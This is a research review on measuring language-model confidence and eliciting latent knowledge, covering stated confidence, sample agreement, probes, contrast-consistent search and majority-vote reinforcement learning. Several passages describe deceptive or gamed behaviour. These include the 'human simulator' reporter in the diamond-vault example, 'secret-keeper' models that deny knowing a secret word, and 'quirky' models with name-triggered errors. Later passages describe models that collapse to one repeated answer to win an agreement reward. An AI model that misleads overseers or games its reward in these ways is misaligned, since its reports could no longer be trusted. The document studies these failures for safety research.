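Ghosh and colleagues expected the three formats for stated confidence to correlate with one another at 0.60 or higher. The first format asked for a number from 0 to 100, and the second asked for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The third let the model answer or pass. A right answer gained one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero, so a model should answer whenever its confidence is above two thirds.

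The stated confidence number correlated 0.13 with the labels and −0.07 with the decision to answer, while the labels correlated 0.25 with that decision. Even when a model stated a confidence of at least 90, it declined to answer 27% of the time. If the formats were equivalent versions of one test, a correlation of 0.25 between them would limit the validity of each to about √0.25 = 0.50. Stated confidence in these models therefore fails a test of reliability, regardless of how it compares with other signals.

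#### What the probe had learned

The probe's second place is less informative than it seems, because Ghosh and colleagues trained it to predict whether a question's semantic entropy would be above or below the median rather than whether the answer would be right. Since the probe learned to predict disagreement between samples, it is not an independent check on agreement, and any correlation between the two is poor evidence of convergent validity.

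The researchers also trained a classifier on word counts from the question, with no access to the model, and compared it with the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked. The classifier did at least as well as the probe in 12 of 24 combinations, including 9 of the 11 that involved factual questions. The probe always did better at its best layer, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.88 in one case, but choosing the best of 21 layers biases the comparison in the probe's favor.

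The study is good evidence that agreement carries more information than stated confidence in small Qwen models. It does not show how agreement compares with a probe trained on correctness.

### Stated confidence in newer models

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked both models the same 100 trivia questions and had them state a confidence with each answer. They then drew three more samples for each question and measured agreement as the share that matched the original answer. After they removed one disputed question, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement.

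Repeated errors account for most of DeepSeek's low score on agreement. It made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra samples gave the same wrong answer. Even with full agreement on every right answer, those four errors would have tied with the right answers, and the AUROC would have been (5 + 4 × 0.5)/9 = 0.78, only slightly above the actual score.

Stated confidence must have separated those four errors from the right answers quite well. It scored 0.956 over all nine errors, so even if it was perfect on the other five, it scored at least about 0.90 on these four. DeepSeek therefore tended to state lower confidence in wrong answers that it repeated every time than in right ones.

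The evidence is thin, because the two models made 17 errors between them and only six were unanimous. If one of DeepSeek's unanimous errors had received no support from the other samples, the AUROC of agreement would have risen by about 0.06. The researchers also matched answers against a list of accepted names, which may have hurt agreement's performance because a right answer in unusual wording could count as a disagreement.

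Agreement did even worse when treated as a probability. For Sonnet, its Brier score was 0.148, while always stating the model's accuracy of 92% would have scored 0.074. Meyer and colleagues used the raw share of matching samples, without the recalibration that helped agreement in the Qwen study.

Stated confidence was also less sensitive to wording than in the Qwen models. The researchers showed each model its own answer and asked in three equivalent ways how likely it was to be right. Changing the wording shifted the stated confidence by only 0.04 to 0.08 on average, but still moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. A product that hides low-confidence answers would therefore treat some of them differently after a small change to its prompt.

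### Results from other models

In an early comparison, *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) tested five kinds of signal in eight Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. Probes trained on thousands of labelled examples were the most reliable, but agreement and stated confidence were workable alternatives in models trained to follow instructions. The models were weak by current standards and answered only about 11% to 27% of the factual questions correctly.

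Untrained stated confidence was also a poor signal in later studies of small models. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. On trivia, the AUROC was 0.70 for stated confidence, 0.79 for agreement and 0.84 for the probability of the answer's tokens, which requires no extra samples. On grade-school mathematics, the model's average stated confidence was 99%, but its accuracy was 65%. The AUROC of stated confidence there was 0.55, close to guessing.

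Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence did no better in Cacioli (2026), *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. It scored 0.55 on 1,000 trivia questions, while probes scored between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and token. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.63 for untrained stated confidence in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

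In the forecasting study, stated confidence and a probe trained on correctness ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.758 and 0.756. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093. The model's stated confidence was roughly accurate at low values but too high above 50%. Answers it gave with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those it gave with 75% confidence were right 44% of the time. Because the two signals ranked answers about equally well, adjusting the stated figures without changing their order could probably have removed much of the difference in calibration. For GLM-4.5-Air, a larger general-purpose model, the probe was also better at ranking.

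The table brings the comparisons together. Figures are AUROCs unless marked otherwise, and the stated confidences come from models without special confidence training.

| Study | Model | Questions | Agreement | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahaut and colleagues | Falcon and Mistral, 7–47 billion parameters | Facts | Workable after instruction training | Workable after instruction training | Most reliable |
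| Hobelsberger and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Trivia | 0.79 (5 samples) | 0.70 | – |
| Cacioli | Gemma 3, 4 billion | Trivia | – | 0.55 | 0.62–0.84 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Facts | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5–7 billion | Facts and mathematics | Resolution 0.064 (10 samples) | Resolution 0.032 | Resolution 0.052 |
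| Sarfati and colleagues | Forecasting model, 8 billion | News events | – | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Sarfati and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | News events | – | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Meyer and colleagues | DeepSeek Flash | Trivia | 0.77 (3 samples) | 0.96 | – |
| Meyer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | Trivia | 0.79 (3 samples) | 0.94 | – |

### Why the results conflict

The trivia results are the easiest to compare because all three studies took their questions from TriviaQA. Agreement scored about the same for a small Llama model, DeepSeek Flash and Sonnet (0.77 to 0.79), but stated confidence scored 0.55 and 0.70 in the small models and about 0.95 in the newer ones. The conflict therefore seems to come mainly from stated confidence, which is much more informative in capable models.

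The subject of the questions affects probes more than it affects agreement or stated confidence. In Li and colleagues' tests, a probe trained on mathematics scored 0.84 on new mathematics problems but only 0.64 on factual questions, where agreement did better. The probe and agreement scores come from slightly different versions of the model, because the researchers gave the probed version extra training in mathematics.

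Meyer and colleagues drew only three extra samples, which explains a small part of the difference. Three samples give only four possible levels of agreement, so many answers tie. In Cole and colleagues' tests of PaLM, going from three samples to ten raised the AUROC by about 0.04. With a gain of that size, agreement would still have a much lower AUROC than stated confidence for both DeepSeek and Sonnet.

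Mistakes in the answer key matter more as models improve, because a few that barely affect the results for a model that gets half the questions wrong can dominate them for one that gets 90% right. A right answer that the key marks wrong looks like a confident, unanimous error. When Meyer and colleagues checked the apparent errors by hand, 5 of DeepSeek's 14 and 4 of Sonnet's 12 were either right answers or answers to the disputed question. Ghosh and colleagues checked 200 grades and found five mistakes, all on mathematics.

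The calibration results conflict mostly because some studies recalibrated the scores and others did not. Stated confidence was the best-calibrated signal in the Qwen study after recalibration, but it was worse calibrated than the probe in the forecasting study, which did not recalibrate. None of these studies tested all three signals (agreement, stated confidence and a probe trained on correctness) on a leading model from 2026.

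### Combining the signals

If two signals miss different errors, combining them should detect more errors than either one alone. The gains so far have been small. When Meyer and colleagues averaged stated confidence and agreement, the AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek and fell from 0.937 to 0.926 for Sonnet. Both changes could easily be due to chance. Hobelsberger and colleagues combined agreement with the probability of the answer's tokens. This gained at most 0.014 over token probability alone on three question sets and lost 0.05 on mathematics.

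*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) offers a way to predict which errors a combination can catch. It sorts errors into four kinds by whether the samples match and whether the model gives its answer a high token probability, which is different from stated confidence.

| | Samples differ | Samples match |
|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | Drift: agreement can detect it | Entrenched: neither signal can detect it |
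| **Low token probability** | Confabulation: both can detect it | Knotted: token probability can detect it |

A model makes a knotted error when it gives the same wrong answer in every sample but spreads its probability over several tokens, for instance because it could word that answer in many ways. Adding token probability to agreement helps only if many errors are knotted. For entrenched errors, Chauhan recommends asking a second model from a different developer, which works only if that model doesn't make the same mistake.

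Chauhan tested the grid on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, drawing five samples per question. On trivia, the best measure of agreement had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama, 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for Gemini. Token probabilities and judgements by other models also did worse on the two larger models. Chauhan says this is because more of the larger models' errors are entrenched. Mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern, and Meyer and colleagues found many such mistakes in questions from the same collection.

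All the signals did poorly on questions that have no answer. The models invented an answer 88% to 93% of the time, and no signal scored above 0.59. Chauhan classes most of these inventions as entrenched, including 62% of Llama's answers and 72% of GPT-4o's. The GPT-4o figure is weak evidence because the model's agreement score was zero for every question, so the method put every answer in the "samples match" column. Llama's figure is stronger evidence because its scores varied.

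The grid also predicts that errors about famous subjects will be entrenched and errors about obscure ones will be confabulations. In PopQA, 87% of Llama's answers about popular subjects had matching samples and high probability, compared with 13% for obscure subjects. But these shares include right answers as well as wrong ones, and a model will be consistent and confident about famous subjects it knows well.

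DeepSeek's four unanimous errors suggest that stated confidence could be another way to detect entrenched errors, which agreement misses. This would work if capable models state lower confidence in those answers. Testing it would take hundreds of unanimous errors with carefully checked labels.

### Training a model to state its consistency

Sampling ten answers every time takes a lot of compute, so Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to report the result of sampling in a single reply. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli counted the right answers to each question and trained the model to state a matching confidence, from 5% for none right to 95% for all ten.

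The preregistered version failed. It used only questions where the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the target confidences were high. The model learned to state high confidence almost every time, and its AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. When the targets were shuffled between questions, the AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement did not come from learning the format alone.

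Nearly every reply from the trained model stated one of two confidence levels, 95% or 5%. Its answers were right 77% of the time when it stated 95% and 22% of the time when it stated 5%. Its overall accuracy also fell, from 57% to 50%. Cacioli chose the successful version after seeing the first one fail, so the result needs replication.

The targets were based on correctness rather than agreement, so calculating them required an answer key. If ten samples give the same wrong answer, agreement is 100% but the target is 5%. The key allowed the model to learn that some of its most consistent answers were wrong. Cacioli's AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" also depends on an answer key. It measures how well the number of right samples predicts whether one more answer will be right, so it is not evidence about agreement.

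Li and colleagues used a similar target but had the model state its confidence before answering. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for right answers and for stating a confidence close to the share of its attempts that were right. After the model was trained on mathematics alone, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 on mathematics, 0.74 on programming and 0.70 on factual questions, compared with 0.80, 0.69 and 0.75 for agreement. The trained confidence therefore came fairly close to agreement and worked on subjects outside its training.

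### Do models act on their confidence?

Weak correlations between signals could mean that the model has no single state of confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested for one by trying to change it. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to decline, and shifted its activations along a direction that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence answers. The model declined 66.5% of questions when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

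The direction may not represent confidence alone. The researchers found it by contrasting cases according to the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining, so it probably also captures some general tendency to decline. The experiment shows that something in the model's activations controls whether it answers, but it is less clear that this is a judgement about whether the answer is right.

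Kumaran and colleagues compared stated confidence with a measure based on answer probabilities in GPT-4o, Gemma, DeepSeek and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. The correlation between the two was only about 0.3 to 0.4, but each helped to predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for the other. Gemma's activations just before its answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% in the probability-based measure. The researchers conclude that both measures capture only part of a richer internal state, which would explain why confidence signals overlap but aren't interchangeable.

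That internal state was only loosely related to whether the answers were right. The same activations distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59, and pushing Gemma from low to high confidence lowered its accuracy on the questions it answered by only five points, from 59% to 54%. So a model can use its confidence to decide whether to answer, as Herrmann and Levinstein's account of belief requires, even if that confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right.

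### Cost and access

Measuring agreement takes by far the most computation. In Li and colleagues' tests on mathematics, majority voting took about 9,550 tokens per question to produce a confidence estimate. A model trained to state its confidence after answering took 840, and one trained to state it before answering took 10. On factual questions, the figures were about 1,690, 120 and 10. Stating confidence before answering also lets a system send a hard question to a stronger model without first generating a failed answer.

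Agreement and stated confidence need only the model's replies. Token probabilities need a provider that reveals them, and probes need activations and labelled examples. The first three produce a score without labels, but turning that score into a reliable probability requires a set of questions with known answers. The result needs checking again whenever the model, the temperature or the wording of the confidence request changes.

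## Using consistency to elicit what a model does not say

Every comparison so far used questions with known answers. Consistency would be most valuable where the answers aren't known, either because people can't check them or because the model has information it doesn't report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls this unreported information latent knowledge and uses an imaginary security system to illustrate the problem of extracting it.

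### Two reporters that give the same answers

An AI system guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show if the system carried out a given plan. The owners watch the predicted video and reject plans that seem to end badly. But under some plans, a thief might tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, even though no one watching the video could see it.

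The owners could add a reporter, an extra output that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor has computed about the diamond. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the video. The two give the same answers, and so score equally, when people label every training case correctly. But when people make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistakes.

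The two reporters differ when a plan makes the camera show a diamond that is gone. If the owners ask whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. Each would repeat its answer every time. Rewording the question wouldn't expose the human simulator, since a person who had seen the video would answer the new version in the same way.

Agreement has the same weakness when a model steadily states something it doesn't believe. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes two kinds of models trained to do this. "Quirky" models make systematic errors when a certain name, such as Bob, appears in the prompt. "Secret-keeper" models use a piece of information, such as a secret word, but deny knowing it when asked. If a model gives its trained false answer 99% of the time, ten samples will all match about 90% of the time, the same rate as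 for a true answer with the same probability. Probes on the quirky models' middle layers could often recover the right answer whatever the model wrote, but training a probe usually requires labelled examples.

### Consistency between different statements

Agreement compares answers to one question, while logical consistency compares answers to different questions. A model that always answers yes to both "Is Lima east of Miami?" and "Is Lima west of Miami?" has perfect agreement but contradicts itself. If it instead answers yes 60% of the time to one question and 40% of the time to the other, its probabilities are consistent but its samples for each question disagree.

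Logical checks can expose errors that repetition misses. The diamond's owners could compare two nearly identical plans, one with visible tampering and one with hidden tampering. A human simulator would report tampering only in the visible case, and this mismatch might reveal that it is a simulator. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing such mismatches in training, but objected that a reporter could learn which checks people can make and give answers that pass them. They suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth. However, they describe their argument as far from watertight, and think that some check might make honest answers the easiest way to stay consistent.

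Many wrong sets of answers can pass a consistency check. Ten statements and their negations can be labeled true or false in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million. Requiring each statement and its negation to have opposite labels leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Only one of these labelings is entirely correct, and the others include one that is wrong about every statement. Logical links between the ten statements would rule out more labelings, but false answers that are consistent with one another would still pass.

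### Searching for a direction that behaves like truth

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) uses logical consistency to train a probe without labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations for each statement and trains a linear probe to convert them into the probability that the statement is true, written p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no".

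Before training, the researchers subtract the average "yes" activations from every "yes" version and the average "no" activations from every "no" version. Otherwise a probe could detect which word comes last and always return p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, which is perfectly consistent and says nothing about cats. Training then adjusts the probe to minimize the average of

L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

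The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always returning 0.5, so the confidence term on the right penalizes the probe unless at least one probability is close to zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
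| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss, so the loss can't be used to tell which side is true. The researchers tried both ways of reading the probe and reported whichever was more accurate.

Burns and his co-authors reasoned that few features of a network besides truth would satisfy both terms. They tested six models on ten sets of questions with two possible answers, covering subjects such as the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the test sets. For the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, while the models' own answers, corrected for favouring one option, were right 67.2% of the time. The probe was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt as those answers were. A probe trained on labels reached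 83.7%.

In the most relevant test for latent knowledge, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, meant to lead the models into further errors. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of the probe on UnifiedQA's activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In this model, at least, the activations still contained the information needed for right answers when the prompt made the output worse.

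### Any feature can satisfy the loss

Sebastian Farquhar, who later led the *Nature* study of semantic entropy, and his colleagues showed that the loss can't single out truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, take any yes-or-no property of a question, however irrelevant. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose a probe returns

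p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

A probe that classified questions by whether they had an even number of letters would score perfectly, because its two probabilities would always add up to 1 and one of them would always be zero, so both terms of the loss would be zero. The researchers also prove that, with a symmetrical version of the loss, any probe can be converted into another with the same loss that gives any chosen set of answers.

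These proofs don't establish that a linear probe can represent every such property, or that training would find it. In practice, what a probe learns depends on which features stand out in the activations. To test this, the researchers appended "Banana" to a random half of their film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. Many of the contrast-consistent probes identified the added word perfectly, though others that differed only in their random starting values did not.

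In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on reviews and included her opinion, chosen at random, on whether this one was positive. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and his co-authors note that the probes may instead have detected whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt.

That explanation doesn't fit the next experiment, in which Alice gave no opinion on the test question. Earlier examples in the prompt showed her classifying texts correctly, except that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while two simpler unsupervised methods usually gave the right answer. The probes that matched Alice's answers resemble the human simulator, since their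 output was what a character would say.

Burns suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs may be about as consistent as knowledge is. More logical checks would exclude a feature like "Banana" but not the beliefs of a coherent character.

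Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the failure to the method's unstated assumption that knowledge is the next most prominent difference. The paper proposes grouping similar activations and subtracting each group's own average, which can remove a distraction such as an added word.

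### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a stronger requirement than logical consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, labels a whole set of statements true or false so that the model can predict each label from all the others. It searches for labels with a high score

U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements) − I

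Here yᵢ is the label of statement xᵢ, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose one statement is that honesty is more harmless than lying, and another is that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. Labeling one "true" raises the probability a model assigns to "true" for the other, because both follow from the same idea of harmlessness.

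The search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks a statement, gives it the label the model rates most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To help it escape poor starting points, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, though less often as the search goes on. The separate repair step matters because contradictions barely lower the score. With α at its usual starting value of 50, raising the probability of one label from 0.6 to 0.9 adds about 20 points, while a contradictory pair subtracts 2.

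Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from other sources. The table gives the models' accuracy on new examples. In the column for sampled labels, each label is the majority of ten answers from GPT-4o.

| Task | Reference labels | Coherence | Sampled GPT-4o labels | Contrast-consistent probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
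| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

The reference labels are the correct answers, except for the choice of replies, where each comes from a single human annotator. On TruthfulQA, coherence across many statements scored nine points higher than agreement across samples. The labels came from different models, so the comparison isn't clean, but GPT-4o had the advantage of extensive training on human feedback. The result on author gender is also notable because people were right only about 60% of the time.

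TruthfulQA was public before Llama 3 was trained, so the model might have seen the answers. Wen and her co-authors could not inspect the training data, but they point out that the model scored only about 60% when asked directly, before any further training, and that their true-or-false format differs from the original questions.

Coherent labels can still be wrong. Models learned much less when the researchers replaced the method's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random. The researchers suspect that the method's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's understanding of the task better. The method did no better than guessing when they defined good poems as those that mention the sun, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem points to that preference. They conclude that the method can elicit only concepts already salient to the model, and that people still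 have to check whether the model has understood the concept as intended.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) derives a similar condition theoretically. It treats this method, debate between models and related techniques as ways to increase the joint probability that the original pretrained model assigns to a model's behaviours. It proves that this improves accuracy when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generates the real data. Coherence alone can't establish whether the pretrained model meets that condition.

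### Stress tests from 2026

The benchmarks in these studies may have been unusually easy. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that in most of them truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and tested several methods on Llama 3.1, including contrast-consistent search and a substitute for Internal Coherence Maximization that needs less compute.

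When a character in the prompt endorsed one of two solutions to a mathematics problem at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. Almost every method sorted politicians' statements better by political leaning than by factual accuracy, even when the question in the prompt was about accuracy. These results fit the view that unsupervised methods find whatever stands out most.

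Unbalanced training examples made malicious computer commands harder to detect. When at least 99% of the examples were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained instead on labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion one. Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On mathematics, contrast-consistent search did at least as well when trained only on wrong solutions as when trained on a balanced set, but much worse when trained only on right ones.

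The researchers also mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. The methods gave the two kinds of statement similarly confident scores. Combining several probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped in some tests but not reliably.

Canavan and colleagues did not test the full coherence method or train models on the labels, and they acknowledge that some of their datasets are artificial. They worry most that failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no labels to check the answers against. A probe could learn political leaning instead of truth and still return confident, consistent answers.

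### When agreement becomes the reward

Developers can also use agreement to change a model. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely, and it usually requires an answer key or a program that checks answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead had the model answer each test question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

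| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

After training, some models' average accuracy was higher than the accuracy of their majority vote had been before training. Training therefore did more than make these models repeat their original most common answers. Zuo and colleagues explain that the votes become more accurate as the model improves, so later training uses better labels.

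Part of the gain may have little to do with knowledge. Before training, the smallest Qwen model scored lower on the easiest MATH-500 problems (25.9%) than on those of middle difficulty (36.3%). With training, its replies to the easiest problems shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, so it may have learned to finish within the 3,072-token limit. Wen and colleagues also cite evidence that even random rewards raise Qwen models' scores on some benchmarks, though not Llama's.

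Wrong labels can help in training because they can still produce mostly correct rewards. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers also differ from a wrong label and correctly earn 0. Suppose 10 of 64 answers give the same wrong result, 4 are right and the other 50 are scattered errors. The majority vote makes the wrong result the label, yet 50 of the 64 rewards (78%) are correct. However, the only answers that earn a reward are wrong. If 60 of the 64 answers gave the same wrong result and the other four were different errors, only 6% of the rewards would be correct.

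#### Uniform but wrong

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analysed a range of rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence, and found that they all sharpen the model's initial preferences. Suppose a wrong answer starts with probability 0.4 and the right one with 0.3. If each round of training doubles the odds of the leading answer, the wrong answer's probability rises to about 0.84 after three rounds.

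| Rounds of training | Leading answer (wrong) | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% |

If the leading answer had been right, the same training would have raised accuracy from 40% to 96%. Agreement after five rounds is about 96% whether the leading answer is right or wrong, so it is no longer even the weak sign of a possible error that it was at the start.

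A later check can't select the right answer once it has disappeared from the samples. Some researchers add a reward for variety to prevent this. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that a reward that treats all answers alike preserves their ranking. Such a reward can therefore keep the right answer among the samples but can't move it ahead of a wrong answer that ranks higher. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tracks how dominant the leading answer to each problem is during training and how often that answer changes.

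*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides voting error into the part that comes from drawing too few samples and the bias that would remain with endless samples. These parts correspond to problems of reliability and validity. The paper concludes that identifying the bias generally requires outside information, so its method reduces only the effects of sampling. The method matched or beat the best existing version of majority-vote training in 24 of 30 tests.

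Long training on agreement can also make a model give the same answer to different questions. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers to 17,398 competition problems in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). Accuracy on other tests at first rose as fast as with real labels, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed as the reward for agreement rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This earns the maximum reward because every sample matches. Stopping early preserves the gains, but choosing when to stop requires a small set of questions with known answers.

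He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with every reward of this type that they tested, and its timing depended mainly on the original model. Training on small, specialized sets of questions avoided collapse even when every initial majority answer was wrong, which may be why training on a short test can work well. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports more stable training when the reward doesn't come only from the current model's answers to the original wording of a question. This makes it harder for a model to earn rewards by repeating itself, but it would still be rewarded for a misconception that persists when the question is reworded.

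### What would make an internal state a belief

The failures of contrast-consistent search support Herrmann and Levinstein's warning that coherence alone can't identify a belief. They expect many structures inside a network to be roughly coherent, even across a wide range of sentences, so they also require a belief-like state to be accurate, uniform across subjects and used by the model. Accuracy alone isn't enough either, since a probe may track something that merely coincides with truth on the questions tested. Uniformity would help with that problem. If one representation works across subjects, researchers could find it on questions they can check and then read it on questions they can't. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that some philosophical accounts of belief don't require internal representations.

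In the vault example, a human simulator, which reports what a viewer would conclude, gives answers that are coherent and are accurate wherever people can check. A more promising test is whether the predictor uses the information to make its predictions. It needs to represent the tampering to predict the video correctly, but it doesn't need to represent what a viewer would conclude. Christiano and colleagues list a similar sign of knowledge, in which a feature of the computation improves the system's performance by tracking the fact. Researchers could test for this by altering the feature and checking whether the predictions get worse.

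However, a model can use a representation of a belief without holding that belief. When a language model continues a story about Alice, it uses a representation of her opinions to predict what she will say, and altering that representation would change the text. This change would show that the model represents Alice's beliefs, but not that it shares them.

### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools resemble the reporter in the vault example. In December 2025, Anthropic listed work on "activation oracles", language models trained to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. A user could ask what a model has computed without first choosing a property and training a probe for it. But the oracle is also trained, so it might learn to give a plausible description instead of an accurate one, and could repeat it every time.
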